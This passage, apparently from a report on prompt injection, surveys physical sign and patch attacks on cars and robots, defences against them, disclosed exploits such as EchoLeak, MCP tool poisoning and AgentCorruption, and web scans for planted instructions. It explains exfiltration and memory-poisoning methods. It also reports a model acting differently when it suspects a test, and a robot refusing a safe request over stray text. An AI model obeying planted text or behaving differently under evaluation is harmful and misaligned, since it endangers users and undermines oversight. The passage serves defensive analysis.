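A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Mythos 5.2 (the same model as Fable 5.2), which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of its behaviour, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. The audit covers behaviour in general, not injection, and cheema complains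 that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. If an artificial-looking mailbox makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a planted email, the tests will understate how often attacks succeed. Anthropic could estimate the effect by planting the same harmless injection in simulated mailboxes and in the real mailboxes of staff who had agreed to it.

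## Physical experiments with signs, objects, robots and vehicles

An attacker could use anything in view of an agent's camera to attack the agent. For a delivery robot or a self-driving car, that includes road signs, posters, parcels and other vehicles, most of which belong to strangers.

Researchers have tried adversarial patches, which make a vision system misperceive an object, and physical prompt injection, which puts readable instructions in the scene. Patches came first, and researchers have tested them on commercially sold cars.

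### Patches on traffic signs

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put printed stickers on a stop sign and made an image classifier misread it. Their method, called RP2, searches for a pattern that works from a range of distances and angles. The search has to be run on a model, and carmakers keep theirs secret, so an attacker has to compute the pattern on a public model and hope that it also works on the car's.

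*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind against a commercial system in a real car. Two later papers also reported successes, one on a Tesla and the other on a car it did not identify. Each of these two tested only one model of car, so neither could show whether the attacks work on cars in general.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four 2023 and 2024 cars from brands that sell well in the US. They rebuilt three published attacks that use patches meant to hide a sign from the car, and computed each pattern on two public models. They set up stop signs and 25 mph signs on an empty rooftop car park and drove towards them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. Because not every car recognised both signs, they had 30 combinations of attack, public model,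 sign and car, and they ran each one three times.

The patch worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research model to another.

Both successes involved the same car and its stop-sign detection. Two of the six patterns worked on that function, and all 24 combinations involving other functions or cars failed. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular driver, as it was in Anthropic's computer-use test. It also understates what attackers could do if they borrowed or rented a car, as Wang and colleagues did, and found out which patterns work before using one. One of the two successful attacks had transferred between research models less than 20% of the time, so those earlier rates would not have helped to predict the result.

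The researchers think this is partly because the cars store signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds. A car with this memory needs to recognise the sign only once as it approaches.

The effect on an attack is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works with probability p at each of them. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time, which has a probability of

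pⁿ.

To make the car register a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of ten attempts has a 90% chance of success, the chance of hiding a real sign all ten times is 35%, while the chance of making a false sign register at least once is almost 100%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for the car's memory of detected signs, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full access to the model. The same memory should make false signs more dangerous, but the researchers only calculated this and did not test false signs on the four cars.

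Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that was fooled had it and the car without it was never fooled. The low speed may also have helped, since a slow approach gives a car more chances to detect a sign. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the sign to the driver at the right moment, so we can't tell from the tests whether any car would have driven through a junction.

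*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a defence against RP2 patches on a real 35 mph sign, photographed from four distances of up to 4.58 metres. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases without the defence and in 12 of 16 with it. The 16 cases come from only four photographs, all taken from much less than the distance a car would need to react. The paper leaves tests against attackers who adapt to the defended classifier for future work.

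### Text that a robot reads

Physical prompt injection requires a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input and can read text in them. Roboticists use these models as planners because they can handle situations that nobody programmed them for.

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of attack by what goes wrong first. A patch makes the system perceive an object incorrectly. In an injection, the system reads text in its surroundings correctly but wrongly treats it as a command.

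Attacks that use written text should transfer between models more easily than attacks that use computed patterns, because any model that can read can take in a sentence, whereas a pattern has to fit the quirks of a particular model. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give some evidence from digital images. They used the weights of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to compute faint noise that redirected an agent built on it. The noise worked up to 94% of the time on that model, at most 14% of the time on another small open model, and almost never on GPT-4o.

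Text in a scene can also mislead a model without giving it an order, as a false label on a jar would. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when the picture contained misleading words.

### From simulators to a robotic vehicle

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked three systems on screen before printing any signs: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a driving agent, and a drone searching for a police car. Their attacker is a rehearsing attacker who can try out signs on the same model and also knows the task and the developer's instructions. A program searched for the words and colours that worked best across many images of a scene, because a real attacker can't know which picture the camera will take.

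The models were GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B, both from 2024. These are the success rates on images that the search had not used:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

For images used in the search, the highest rate in the paper's tables is 92.5%, for InternVL in the police-car task, although the introduction gives a maximum of 95.5% for that task. In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

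The landing task also ran as a continuous simulated flight, in which the drone's decisions determined where it went. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues blocked the path of a small robotic vehicle in a hallway with a second one. They took photographs with the robot's camera in different positions and light, and scored the model's command for each. GPT-4o's command was to go ahead in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with the sign to one side. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%. These are rates of bad commands, not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a crash, then gave the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

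Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knows less: the system's name, but not the user's request. The attacker also can't test anything on the system beforehand. The researchers selected texts in advance and put them on ordinary objects such as bags and posters. They tested ten models in two simulators, one of a city and one of indoor spaces, and then six models on a camera-equipped ground vehicle in an office, on one floor of a building, and outdoors.

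In the simulators, most success rates were above 70%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 35%. On the vehicle, the rates ranged from 80% for Llama 3.2 90B to 98% for three other models. All ten models are from 2024 or earlier. An attack counted as a success if the model's output contained a certain word, such as "stop". This test is reasonable when the model has to choose from a short list of driving commands, as it did on the vehicle. In the simulated question-answering task, however, an attack could have counted as a success even if the model mentioned the text only to reject it.

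Neither of these experiments used a commercial car running its own driving software or took place on a public road with traffic. The evidence for prompt injection therefore comes from less realistic tests than the evidence for patches, which includes tests on commercial cars in a car park.

### A robot arm and twenty notes

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 notes of four types and measured how well each one worked, rather than searching for the best text. The task was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed a real workspace with each note on the table, in three layouts, and asked three models to plan the robot arm's next move, which the arm did not carry out. Each model received the user's command in three forms, which named only the basket, named the item as well, or stated the whole sorting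 rule. With a harmless control note and ten repetitions of each combination, there were 5,670 trials.

The attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The control note never caused the kind of error the attacks were meant to cause.

These averages are much lower than those in the other two studies, probably because of the choice of notes. Five of the 20 notes were generic labels, which never worked. Notes that claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the form of the command. The most effective note averaged 80% across all three models. An attacker would use that note and leave out the 15 or so weak ones, as the search programs in the other studies did. With the weak notes left out, the results on GPT-4o, which all three studies tested, are not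 very far apart.

Counterintuitively, notes that replaced the sorting rule worked better when the user's command was more detailed. They worked 38% of the time on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o when the user had stated the whole rule, but never when the user had simply named a basket. The more detailed command apparently gave the attacker a rule to replace.

The models also had to explain their plans, and in 99.9% of the successful attacks the explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the text and deferred to it. They attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention and warn that a more noticeable note might defeat it. Their figures only partly support inattention as the cause. Qwen's explanations left the note out in about 80% of the failed attacks, which suggests inattention. But in the other 20%, about 345 trials, Qwen mentioned the note and rejected it,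 compared with 90 trials in which it complied. By the same calculation, GPT-4o complied in about three-quarters of the trials in which it mentioned the note. So Qwen seems to have been both worse at noticing the notes and better at rejecting them. The researchers classified the explanations by keywords, and a model's explanation is an imperfect record of what caused its answer, so neither interpretation is certain.

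### What has to be in place

Unlike an email, a sign has to be legible from wherever the robot is. In Ling and colleagues' vehicle tests, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 93% of the time from one metre, 70% from four metres and 36% from five. From an angle of 60 degrees, the text worked only 12% of the time on GPT-4o and at most 31% on any model. They call the attack highly robust to viewpoint, but this holds only up to about 20 degrees. Blur from driving over rough grass reduced the rate on GPT-4o from 93% to 30%. Darkness made little difference, and at 9 pm the rates were still between 55% and 97%.

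Larger text can make up for distance, and a vehicle driving towards a sign eventually gets close to it. The limits on distance therefore protect a robot that passes a sign on the far side of a street much better than one that has to drive up to the sign.

Smart glasses are an intermediate case, because the model advises a person and the person acts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, took photographs with smart glasses in more than 200 real places and tested 12 models. In one scenario, a visually impaired wearer asks whether the way ahead is safe, and text near some stairs leads the model to say yes. The attacker knows the kind of place but not what the wearer will ask. The highest success rate was 96% in simulation and 60% in real settings. Some of the texts were in a language the wearer couldn't read, so a human in the loop doesn't necessarily catch the attack.

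The studies require different things of the attacker:

| Study | What the attacker puts in view | What the attacker must know | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A patch on a real traffic sign | How to compute a pattern on a public model | Four commercial cars in a car park |
| Burbano and colleagues | A printed sign | The task, the developer's instructions and the model, with a chance to practise on it | A small robotic vehicle in a hallway |
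| Ling and colleagues | Text on an everyday object | The system's name | A ground vehicle indoors and outdoors |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | A note on the worktable | The task and the baskets | Photographs of a real workspace |
| Li and colleagues | Text in a public or private place | The kind of place | Photographs from smart glasses |

Tuning a sign considerably improves the attacker's chances. In the simulated landing task, Burbano and colleagues' signs worked on GPT-4o in 73% of cases after the full search, compared with 25.5% for well-chosen words in plain black and white and about 6% for poorly chosen words in the best colours. A sign tuned to a single image worked 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones, while a sign tuned to many images kept a rate of about 71%.

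### Signs that should be obeyed

Robots and self-driving cars must sometimes act on signs from strangers, whereas a mail assistant can usually treat instructions in a stranger's email as mere information. A car should stop when a roadworker holds up a stop sign, and a robot should heed a note that says the paint is wet.

Chang and colleagues call the resulting problem trust boundary confusion. They describe three identically worded signs that tell a car to turn right. One directs traffic around a roadblock, one is for a car park unrelated to the journey, and one is a trap at the edge of a cliff. The car can't decide from the wording alone whether to turn. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would need to know which instructions to follow.

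Chang and colleagues tested whether seven models would follow misleading texts, which can let an attacker hijack an agent, and whether they would ignore helpful ones, such as a "road closed" sign. Without any defence, GPT-4o acted on 65% of the helpful texts and 8% of the misleading ones. GPT-5 acted on none of the misleading texts but only 3.7% of the helpful ones, although it could read them. A test containing only attacks would have ranked GPT-5 first, but a robot that never looked at signs would have scored just as well.

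The researchers then tested individual cases on a real robot arm running on GPT-4o. In one, the user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, and the unprotected agent planned to do so despite a handwritten note warning that the toy's paint was still wet. In another, which involved no attack, the agent refused a safe request because a picture near the arm happened to contain words telling people to stop and look.

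Requiring proof of identity would solve the problem in some places. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker could accept commands only from members of the household. But in a street or a disaster zone, nobody can list in advance everyone who might have a good reason to stop a robot.

If a forged sign looks exactly like a genuine one, a robot must either obey some forgeries or ignore some genuine signs, according to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about two indistinguishable situations. But a robot often has evidence besides the sign. Chang and colleagues repeated the drone-landing attack on images and found that their defended system rejected a sign declaring a roof safe, because there were people on the roof. Other claims, such as a sign saying that paint is wet, are much harder to check through a camera.

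Liu and colleagues suggest that designers should ask what a text is allowed to change. A robot has to interpret a sign, then determine which of its skills the sign is allowed to trigger and whether the sign is allowed to alter a safety rule. A filter that looks only for malicious wording is not enough, because it can miss a harmlessly worded sentence that should not override the user.

One rule of this kind would let text in the scene make a robot more careful but never less careful. A sign could then stop a car but couldn't send it through a crossing with people on it. That would have blocked the most dangerous results in the *CHAI* experiments. The rule would also let anyone with a marker pen stop a robot, and it wouldn't cover a detour sign, which redirects a car rather than just stopping it. Some of the most effective notes in the sorting experiment gave a safety reason for avoiding the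 correct basket. Under this rule, the robot should have stopped and asked, but the models chose another basket. Slowness can also be a problem, and *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long.

### Defences and what they cost

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against all 20 notes. The first was a warning in the prompt to ignore any text in the scene. The second was a separate call to the same model, which compared the plan with the user's command and could correct it. The third was a program that found text in the picture and painted over it before the model saw it. The attack success rates were as follows:

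| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking the text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning removed between 75% and 100% of successful attacks, the second check removed between 85% and 100%, and masking removed all of them. The 75% was for GPT-4o, and the warning protected it unevenly. When the user had stated the whole sorting rule, two of the notes still worked every time despite the warning.

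None of the defences made the robot worse at sorting fruit, but sorting fruit doesn't involve reading. The researchers acknowledge that the defences could impair a robot that has to read shelf numbers or medicine labels. The second check also doubles the number of model calls, which matters more for a moving vehicle than for a sorting arm.

Ling and colleagues compared strict and loose versions of the warning and of the masking. Masking all text protected best, but it also removed signs a robot needs in public places. Masking only certain keywords kept more of the useful text but let more attacks through, because the attack texts didn't depend on suspicious words.

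Chang and colleagues measured this drawback directly, on an agent that edits images. A filter that removed any embedded instruction blocked every misleading text and every helpful one. Their own defence calls a model three times, first to list all the text in the picture, then to judge whether it is helpful or misleading, and finally to make the plan. Across seven styles of attack text, misleading texts succeeded at most 5.3% of the time, and the agent still acted on 81% to 100% of the helpful ones. The helpful texts were notices such as a copyright warning, so these figures don't carry over to a robot without further tests. The defence also handled both cases on the robot arm correctly.

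This is the best result so far on the problem of signs that should be obeyed. But if the second call classifies a text as helpful, the third call omits the user's request and plans from the text alone, so one wrong classification gives a stranger's sign full control over the plan. The researchers concede that three calls in a row may also be too slow for driving.

### Attackers who adapt

None of these papers tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it and revised the text to get around it. Samarakoon and colleagues used the same 20 notes with and without defences and left optimised attacks for future work. Chang and colleagues argue that their defence makes attacks harder because an attacker would have to deceive both the model call that reads the text and the one that judges it. That is plausible, but both calls go to the same model, so a text that misleads one may well mislead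 the other. They also offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the pixels, but this doesn't help with a sign in plain words.

Anthropic's coding test suggests that this gap is serious, because a stronger attacker there turned a very low success rate into a very high one. The zeros for Qwen under the first two defences could be equally fragile. The zero for masking is different because the note's wording never reaches the model and so makes no difference. That result depends on whether the program finds all the text in the picture, and Chang and colleagues say such programs sometimes miss some.

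A test with an adaptive attacker would not be difficult to run, because the photographs and models already exist. It should include signs that the robot ought to obey, because otherwise a defence that makes the robot ignore all text would score best. It should also use current models, because almost all of these studies use GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and we can't infer from its results how a robot built on a model from late 2026 would behave.

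Researchers staged all of these attacks, and none of the papers documents a criminal or a prankster using a sign to take over a working robot or car. Liu and colleagues' survey covers 58 records of attacks up to August 2026, but the records are research papers, and Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers on a type of attack doesn't indicate how often it happens. Attacks using signs are probably attempted less often than attacks by email, because someone has to go to the place and put up the sign, and it reaches only the machines that pass by. An attacker who wants a physical effect may also have an easier method, since researchers have operated the devices in a home through a calendar invitation.

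## Researchers' demonstrations against products in use

The calendar invitation was an attack on the version of Google's Gemini assistant that customers were using at the time. Security researchers have worked this way for decades. They find a weakness in a product on the market, report it privately to the company, allow time for a repair, and then publish.

Unlike a benchmark, a demonstration of this kind tests an attack against the company's own filters and permissions, so nobody has to guess how a simulated mailbox differs from a real one. The researchers can usually rehearse the attack by opening an account with the product and practising until something works.

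But a single success is enough for a publication. Suppose a team makes 1,000 independent attempts and publishes if at least one of them works. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the team will have something to publish with a probability of

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%.

If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, a team that tries many times is practically certain to succeed at least once. With enough attempts, it will probably succeed even if the chance is much lower. A published success therefore barely helps readers tell a rare failure from a constant one. It proves that somebody could steer a particular version of a product on a particular date.

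### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and documents and passing the model whatever seems relevant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that a stranger could use this search to attack a customer's company by sending one email. They named the attack EchoLeak.

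The attacker needed an employee's email address and an email text that Copilot would retrieve. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the attack worked only if Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, so an employee who never used Copilot was not at risk.

Once Copilot had read the email, anything else it had gathered for its answer could leak. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the usual method, which he had already seen in a dozen products. The attacker's text makes the model look up private data and write it into the web address of a link. When a browser requests that address, the attacker's server receives the data. The user usually has to click the link, but EchoLeak worked without a click.

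Microsoft had prepared for this type of attack. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the email got past a classifier for injected instructions, and how the answer then got past a feature that was supposed to remove suspicious links. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found the same kind of failure in Meta's classifiers. The link filter's failure was a gap in ordinary web software, and closing it would have kept the data inside the company even if the model was thoroughly misled.

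Microsoft finished patching EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in May 2025 and announced it in June. Customers did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, which is correct in that it targeted a real product, although there is no known victim.

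### A calendar invitation to Gemini

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published the Gemini study, *Invitation Is All You Need*, in August 2025. They carried out the attack through the text of a calendar invitation, which anyone who knows a person's email address can send. After the victim asked Gemini about their schedule and continued the conversation, Gemini switched lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler in a flat in Tel Aviv. This worked only because the owner had connected these devices to the assistant.

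The attack didn't have to send any data out, so a better filter for links would not have stopped it. Gemini did not require anyone to confirm before a stranger's text could lead to a physical action. The researchers reported the attack to Google in February 2025. Google introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions and better detection of injected text, and said it knew of no malicious use.

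The study covers 14 attack scenarios and rates 73% of the threats it analysed as high or critical. These ratings use the researchers' own risk scale, which combines how practical an attack is with how much harm it would do, so the 73% is not an attack success rate. With Google's new defences taken into account, ratings on the same scale ranged from very low to medium.

### Descriptions that an agent reads before it starts

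The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's provider runs a program called an MCP server, which sends the agent a description of what the tool does. The model needs these descriptions to choose between tools, so they are in the prompt before the agent opens any email.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025 using a malicious tool description. The researchers set up a server with a harmless-looking tool that supplied a random fact each day, and connected it to an assistant that also had access to WhatsApp. The server later changed the tool's description, and the new text led the assistant to send the user's message history to the attacker through the genuine WhatsApp tool.

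This attack depends more on luck than one sent by email, because the user must first connect the attacker's server. After that, the attack can work without the user approving the malicious tool, because a tool the user already trusts sends the message. SmarterArticles concludes that approval prompts were "rendered irrelevant", which is true if the prompt only requests permission for WhatsApp to send a message. If the prompt showed the recipient and the whole text, the user could notice the attack, although people who see dozens of such prompts a day may stop reading them.

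No company could fix this the way Microsoft fixed Copilot, because a tool's description is meant to influence the model. The program that runs the agent can store the description the user accepted and ask for approval again if it changes. This would have caught the WhatsApp attack, but it wouldn't catch a description that was malicious from the start. According to SmarterArticles, OX Security reported a weakness in MCP's basic design in April 2026, a year after the WhatsApp demonstration, and Anthropic replied that the protocol was meant to work that way.

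A later demonstration by the security company Zenity shows how much the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to change. Zenity's malicious server used a tool's description to steal new sales leads from a company's customer database, and the tool's responses to make the agent encrypt the leads there. The theft breaches confidentiality, and the encryption also stops the sales staff from working.

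### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets Claude read and operate web pages. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the same browser could trigger its built-in tasks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that there are nine of these tasks, which start when the user clicks. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from the user, so another extension could forge one with a few lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar.

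The attacker first has to get an extension into the victim's browser, for example by offering one that does something useful. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity under the default settings, and as critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then does the reading silently. To benefit, the attacker would still need a way to collect what Claude had read.

Constantin presents this as one of four July findings that share a flaw, and writes that a model's mistakes become exploitable once it has access to a mailbox. In this case, though, the model made no mistake, since it carried out a built-in task that it received through the channel reserved for the user. The remedy is conventional too, because browsers let a program check whether a click came from a person or a script.

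For the same reason, Anthropic's browser tests from that month provide little evidence about this attack. They measured whether Opus 5 would follow malicious text on a page, but a model could resist all such text and still obey a forged click. LivePI exposed a similar fault in OpenClaw, whose code passed strangers' chat messages to the model as if the user had written them.

### AgentCorruption

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service that companies use to run their own agents. Some of these agents talk to the public, for instance as support chatbots, and others are for internal use. On 8 October 2026, Zenity published findings about the service under the name AgentCorruption.

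*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the attack as a chat with one public agent, which had to have a tool that could make web requests or run commands. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent of this kind and asked it for the temporary credentials that the platform issues to each agent, and it sent them.

The attacker in this first step is the chatbot's user, so this isn't indirect prompt injection. The victims are the company that runs the chatbot and everyone who uses the company's other agents.

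From then on, the researchers didn't need the model. The credentials worked from their own computer, and the default permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could download the other agents' code, read private conversations, fetch the keys to connected services, and write to the agents' long-term memory.

At that point the attack becomes environment-mediated. An employee who has done nothing wrong consults an internal agent, and the agent reads an outsider's instructions from its poisoned memory. The false memories remain after the stolen credentials expire some hours later, which is the delayed effect that Chu warned of.

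Cornelißen observes that only the first step is new and that cloud engineers have known about the rest for years. An employee's laptop with the same credentials would have been just as useful to a thief, but the agent made the theft easier because a chat message was enough.

The repair took most of a year. Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad permissions on 12 January 2026. In February Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents, and in April it closed the credentials report as "informative". Zenity found the permissions unchanged on 22 June, but by 29 September they no longer allowed one agent to call others, read their private conversations or fetch stored secrets. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known malicious use.

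### Whether AgentCorruption was a vulnerability

Zenity describes the access to credentials as an isolation failure "at the platform level", which would make it Amazon's responsibility. An AWS spokesperson called the access "expected and documented". Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, adds that AWS advises customers to give an agent as few permissions as possible, and never more than its user has.

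The documentation supports AWS on the narrow point. AWS's *runtime security best practices* warn that any code running beside the agent can obtain its credentials, and tell customers to limit the agent's permissions. The same page says that the permissions generated by AWS's command-line tool are for development and testing, and tells customers not to use them in a finished product. A company that had followed this advice would have lost control of one agent instead of all of them.

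However, a warning in the documentation is weak protection against a default that the vendor chose. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, says that AWS added one of these warnings to the instructions for its starter toolkit only after Unit 42 had reported the toolkit's default permissions. AWS then removed several of the permissions that Zenity had complained about, so it evidently thought the defaults could be improved.

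Zenity, by contrast, overstates the attack's reach. Its title has a single prompt collapsing "the entire cloud security model", but the attack needed a suitable public agent with default permissions and did not extend beyond one customer's account in one region. "Insecure default" is probably the fairest description, because customers could have protected themselves but many presumably didn't know they had to.

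### What the cases have in common

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The five cases fit this pattern to different degrees:

| Case | Untrusted content | What the attacker could reach | Way out, or action | What failed besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
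| EchoLeak | An email | Company emails and documents | A web address containing the data | Removal of suspicious links |
| Gemini | A calendar invitation | Devices in the home | Operating the devices | No confirmation before acting |
| Poisoned tool description | A description from an MCP server | WhatsApp messages | A WhatsApp message | No check for changed descriptions |
| Claude for Chrome | None (another extension forged a click) | Gmail, Google Docs and calendar | Reading without the user's knowledge | No check that clicks were genuine |
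| AgentCorruption | A chat message, then entries in memory | Other agents' code, conversations and keys | A web request, then stolen credentials | Excessive default permissions |

EchoLeak and the WhatsApp attack match Willison's description exactly. The Gemini attack fits only if the third property is widened to include harmful actions that send no data out, such as operating a boiler. The Claude for Chrome attack matches it least, because the attacker used the agent's access to private data without showing the model any text of their own.

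The trifecta is useful to designers because removing any one of the three properties prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Some defences therefore use rules to separate private data from untrusted content. These rules make an assistant less useful, since most people want it to both read their incoming mail and look things up in their files.

In every case, something besides the model also failed or was missing. Coding agents provide more examples. Many run certain commands without asking because their developers consider those commands safe. In October 2025, Will Vandevanter of the security company Trail of Bits showed that some agents checked only a command's name and ignored its options, which could make a safe command run an attacker's program. Elad Beber of Cymulate had found a related flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic fixed with an update. SmarterArticles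 describes both findings.

Programmers know how to repair faults like these and can verify the repair. Nobody can yet do the same for a model's tendency to follow instructions in the data it reads, and a patch of this kind leaves that tendency unchanged. After May 2025, an attacker could no longer use the same route out of Copilot by sending an email, but one who found another route could have tried much the same attack again. The dozen earlier products Willison cited suggest that there is usually another route.

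### What gets published

Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, because a team that spends a month on a mail assistant without success has little to present at a conference. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organisers counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, but none of the five cases comes with a comparable count.

Many of the groups that demonstrate these attacks also sell protection against them. Zenity announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, about three weeks before it sent AWS its first report. Its account of the encrypted sales leads goes straight from the attack to the layers of defence that Zenity offers. Aim, Invariant Labs and Manifold are also security companies.

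The technical findings are credible despite this interest. Microsoft would hardly have patched Copilot against an invented attack, and AWS never denied that the credentials were accessible. A seller's interest is more likely to affect which products it tests, how dramatic a name it gives the attack and how severe it considers the result, so a careful reader can disregard the promotional language.

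Companies whose products fail the test have the opposite interest, and they control part of the record. Most lists of software flaws rely on CVE numbers, which come from a public catalogue. EchoLeak has one, but Spcnet.it could find none for AgentCorruption, which arguably gave an attacker more. A count of prompt injection flaws based on CVE numbers would therefore miss AgentCorruption, along with any flaw that a company fixed on its own servers without telling anyone.

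Flaws also become public long after they are found. About five months passed between Aim's report on Copilot and publication, and more than nine between Zenity's first report and the announcement of AgentCorruption. The delay protects customers, but it means that only the finders, the companies concerned and perhaps some criminals know about the most recent flaws. Repairs can be much faster. In December 2025, Aikido Security showed that a stranger could obtain access keys by posting an issue in the public repository of Google's Gemini CLI, and Google patched the flaw within four days.

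Leaving out failed attempts makes attacks look easier than they are, while secrecy and delay make flaws look rarer than they are. A company therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how likely an emailed attack is to succeed against its own assistant. The cases are much better evidence about consequences, because they show in detail what a successful attacker could reach.

The statement that nobody has exploited a flaw also calls for caution. Microsoft can search its own logs for traces of EchoLeak, but a thief exploiting AgentCorruption would have used valid credentials, and many of the resulting requests would have looked like those of a legitimate agent. Attackers also exploit this kind of weakness, as the attack on users of the coding tool Cline showed. Finding out how often they do so requires looking for planted text on the web and for agents that acted on it.

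## Scans of the web and records of real attacks

Anyone can search the public web for planted text, and several groups have done so. These searches find attempted attacks, but they rarely show whether an agent read a given text, obeyed it or did any damage, because usually only the agent's user and the company that runs it can notice.

### One page in 124,000

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). These made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also ran targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet.

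The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, because having a language model read every page would have cost too much. The search returned 31,206 matches. Two reviewers sorted these, often in groups that shared the same text, and discarded tutorials and articles about prompt injection, which left 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

An estimate of prevalence should use only Common Crawl, because on Censys and Shodan the researchers retrieved only pages that matched their phrases. Common Crawl had 9,676 affected pages, and

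9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008,

or about one page in 124,000. These pages belong to only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, so a few site owners could change the figure noticeably by editing a template.

Site owners wrote 81% of the Common Crawl instances. Outsiders, who can only add text to someone else's site, wrote the rest, mostly in job advertisements and similar listings. Only 220 instances were in comments, forum posts and the like.

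Khodayari and colleagues sorted the whole collection by apparent purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the agent, for example by asking for random numbers | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extracting private information | 13 |

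Many instances have more than one label, so the column adds up to about 20,000. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but a site owner whose server tells visiting programs to produce random numbers may only want them to stop copying the site. Attempts to steal information, which most of the benchmarks and demonstrations focus on, appear on ten pages in the collection.

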